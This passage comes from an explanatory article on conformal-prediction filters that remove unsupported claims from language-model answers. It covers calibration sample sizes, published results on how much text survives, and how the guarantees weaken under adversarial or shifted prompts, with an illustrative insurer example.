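However, an output with no claims left counts as a success. If the filter empties 80 percent of outputs and 2 percent of all outputs still contain an unsupported claim, the error rate among outputs with any claims left is 10 percent. A buyer therefore needs to set a minimum rate of useful answers here too.

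### A small calibration

Suppose that the insurer's supplier calibrates on nine questions. The highest scores of unsupported claims, in order, are:

none, none, 0.15, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90

A new answer has five claims, with scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.72, 0.60 and 0.40.

| Permitted error rate (α) | Value of k | Threshold | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 0.70 | 3 of 5 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.90 | 1 of 5 |
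| 2% | 10 | None, since there are only nine values | 0 of 5 |

At 2 percent, the formula asks for the tenth of nine values, so the only safe choice is to remove everything. A finite threshold requires k to be no larger than n:

0.98 × (n + 1) ≤ n, so n ≥ 49

With exactly 49 prompts, the threshold is the highest of the 49 values, so a single confidently stated falsehood can determine how much text the system removes from every later answer.

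Even 49 prompts give only weak protection, because the 2 percent is an average over all the calibration sets the supplier might have drawn. About 37 percent of sets of 49 will give a true rate above 2 percent, and about 8 percent will give one above 5 percent. To be 95 percent confident that a particular threshold meets the ceiling, the supplier needs 149 prompts and must again use the highest value. An acceptance test with no failures also requires 149 prompts, because the calculation is the same.

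### How much text remains

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 prompts from each of three datasets and labeled the claims themselves, counting unverifiable claims as unsupported. For biographies, they raised the share of fully supported outputs from about 25 to 80 percent while keeping around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, raising the share by about 15 percentage points required removing a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, a similar improvement required removing about a tenth.

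Some outputs lost far more than the average. GPT-4's biography of the Colombian high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera was reduced to a statement of uncertainty and a recommendation to use a search engine. All these results allow error rates well above 2 percent. The highest level of correctness that Mohri and Hashimoto highlight is 95 percent of outputs, on the mathematics problems.

Later researchers have mainly tried to improve the scores, since a perfect score would remove only unsupported claims. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) trained a combination of four scores to keep as many claims as possible. On medical questions with a permitted error rate of 10 percent, this raised the share of claims kept from 24 to 39 percent.

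Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, combine three language models' estimates of the probability that each claim in an answer is true. Their method ranks the claims from most to least probable and multiplies the probabilities in that order until the product falls below a calibrated threshold. If four claims have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.80, the products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.94 and 0.75, so a threshold of 0.90 keeps the first three claims.

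The table gives the share of claims that each method kept in their test on medical questions.

| Method | 20% of outputs may be faulty | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Cherian and colleagues | 56% | 31% | 18% |
| Noh and colleagues | 71% | 50% | 30% |

The comparison probably makes the original method look worse than it has to be. At a 10 percent error rate, it kept 2 percent of claims here but 24 percent in the earlier study, which used a version of the same medical benchmark. The new method is still a clear improvement, but at a 5 percent error rate it removes 70 percent of the claims, and a 2 percent ceiling would remove more. On biographies, it keeps only 13 percent of claims at a 5 percent error rate.

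Cherian and colleagues also offer a way to keep more text by lowering the guaranteed reliability for difficult prompts. In their example, a model answers a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine. A 90 percent guarantee removes nearly the whole answer, while a 63 percent guarantee keeps nearly all of it. The lower figure is accurate and may help a reader decide how far to trust the answer, but it doesn't help a buyer with a fixed ceiling of 2 percent.

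The guarantee assumes that rewriting the remaining claims as readable prose adds nothing, but a language model does the rewriting and can introduce new false claims. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) proposes calibrating how the model generates answers instead of filtering them afterward, so that no rewriting is needed. A supplier who keeps the filter can show users the list of claims next to the prose or check the final text again.

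### Averages and labels

Like an overall ceiling, a guarantee for the average prompt can hide a high error rate in one group. In a medical test by Noh and colleagues with a permitted rate of 20 percent, the original method left unsupported claims in 16 percent of outputs in the group with the lowest risk of false claims and 27 percent in the group with the highest. Without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee a fixed error rate for every individual prompt only by removing practically everything.

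The guarantee also depends on who labeled the calibration claims. Mohri and Hashimoto note that it works for any definition of support, including an automatic checker's verdicts. If such a checker supplies the labels, the guarantee limits the share of outputs in which the checker would find a fault, rather than the share that actually have one.

A supplier may also advertise a guarantee about a different error. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) uses related statistics to limit how often a detector wrongly flags a prompt that the model answers reliably. This guarantee does not limit how many hallucinations the detector misses, so it cannot show that a system meets a hallucination ceiling.

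### When the prompts change

An adversarial set breaks the assumption that new prompts resemble the calibration prompts. Suppose the insurer's supplier calibrates on ordinary staff questions and gets a threshold of 0.80. On adversarial questions about cover that does not exist, the assistant often invents a clause and repeats it each time it answers, so the false claim gets a high score. The figures below are invented.

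| Threshold | Faulty outputs, ordinary questions | Faulty outputs, adversarial questions | Claims kept, ordinary | Claims kept, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0% | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 0.5% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 8% | 4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the system performs as the supplier promised on ordinary questions, but its hallucination rate on the adversarial set is 15 times the ceiling. If 5 percent of real questions are like those in the adversarial set, the rate in everyday use is 3.4 percent.

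In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found such failures in experiments. They calibrated filters on claims that GPT-4 had written and applied them to answers from smaller models. The share of fully supported outputs often fell below the target, especially in mathematics. Some scoring methods did better in some tests, but they led the filters to remove many true claims.

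In another experiment, they replaced 10, 25 or 50 percent of the true claims in the test outputs with plausible false ones. The share of fully supported outputs dropped sharply as the proportion of planted claims rose. The results show that the scores could not reliably separate convincing falsehoods from true claims. They do not predict failure rates for a real product, because the errors were artificial and another language model judged whether claims were true.

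A guarantee can fail even when the prompts stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports tests of eight small models with different settings for randomness and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Changing these settings after calibration could make the system less reliable than its guarantee implied. A supplier who compresses a model to cut costs therefore has to calibrate it again.

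### Calibrating for harder prompts

The obvious remedy is to calibrate on adversarial prompts. In the insurer's example, this raises the threshold to 0.99 and lowers the adversarial rate to 2 percent, but the assistant then keeps only 8 percent of its claims on ordinary questions. Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off. When they planted false claims in 25 percent of both the calibration and the test material, the filter met its target again, but far more outputs were empty. When they planted false claims in only 10 percent of the calibration material, the filter still fell well short of its target. A supplier therefore has to anticipate how difficult the prompts will be, and if it overestimates the difficulty, the filter removes useful text.

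Calibrating on a realistic mixture of prompts corrects only the average rate. If 5 percent of questions were adversarial, a threshold somewhere between 0.80 and 0.95 would bring the insurer's overall rate down to 2 percent, but more than 10 percent of answers to the adversarial questions would still be faulty.

Setting a separate threshold for each group lets the assistant keep more claims. The insurer could use 0.80 for ordinary questions and 0.99 for adversarial ones. If answers in both groups are about equally long, the assistant keeps about 57 percent of all claims, compared with 8 percent if it uses 0.99 throughout. In the medical test by Noh and colleagues, separate thresholds brought the error rates of the three risk groups to 20 or 21 percent, against a target of 20 percent.

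Each group needs at least 49 calibration prompts of its own for a 2 percent limit, or 149 for 95 percent confidence that a particular threshold meets that limit. The system must also be able to tell which group a question belongs to from the question alone, which is easy for "questions about flood cover" but hard for "questions based on a false premise". Even with the right groups, the assistant keeps only 4 percent of its claims on the adversarial questions, so it meets the ceiling there mostly by withholding claims.

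If the supplier has new prompts but no labels for them, it can reweight the old calibration data. Noh and colleagues calibrated on easy medical questions and tested on hard ones. They then trained a small classifier to estimate which calibration prompts most resembled the test prompts, and gave those more weight. The table shows the results for a permitted error rate of 5 percent.

| Risk of false claims | Faulty outputs before reweighting | After | Claims kept before | After |
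|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6% | 5% | 34% | 29% |
| Medium | 13% | 4% | 42% | 19% |
| High | 8% | 7% | 27% | 28% |

With reweighting, the medium group met the target but lost more than half of the claims previously kept there. The high-risk group still missed the target, and when the permitted error rate was 20 percent, reweighting raised that group's rate from 23 to 25 percent. The method also needs some calibration prompts that resemble the new ones, so it can't correct for questions about invented cover if the supplier has never labeled one.

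A system can also decline prompts that look different from its calibration data. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) describes such a filter for a program that translates instructions into formal logic. The filter measures how far each instruction is from known examples and passes unusual ones to a person. The supplier can limit how often the filter rejects ordinary prompts, but no test on a finite sample can detect every unusual one. An adversarial question about a recently changed exclusion may use almost the same words as an ordinary question, and the filter would then let it through.
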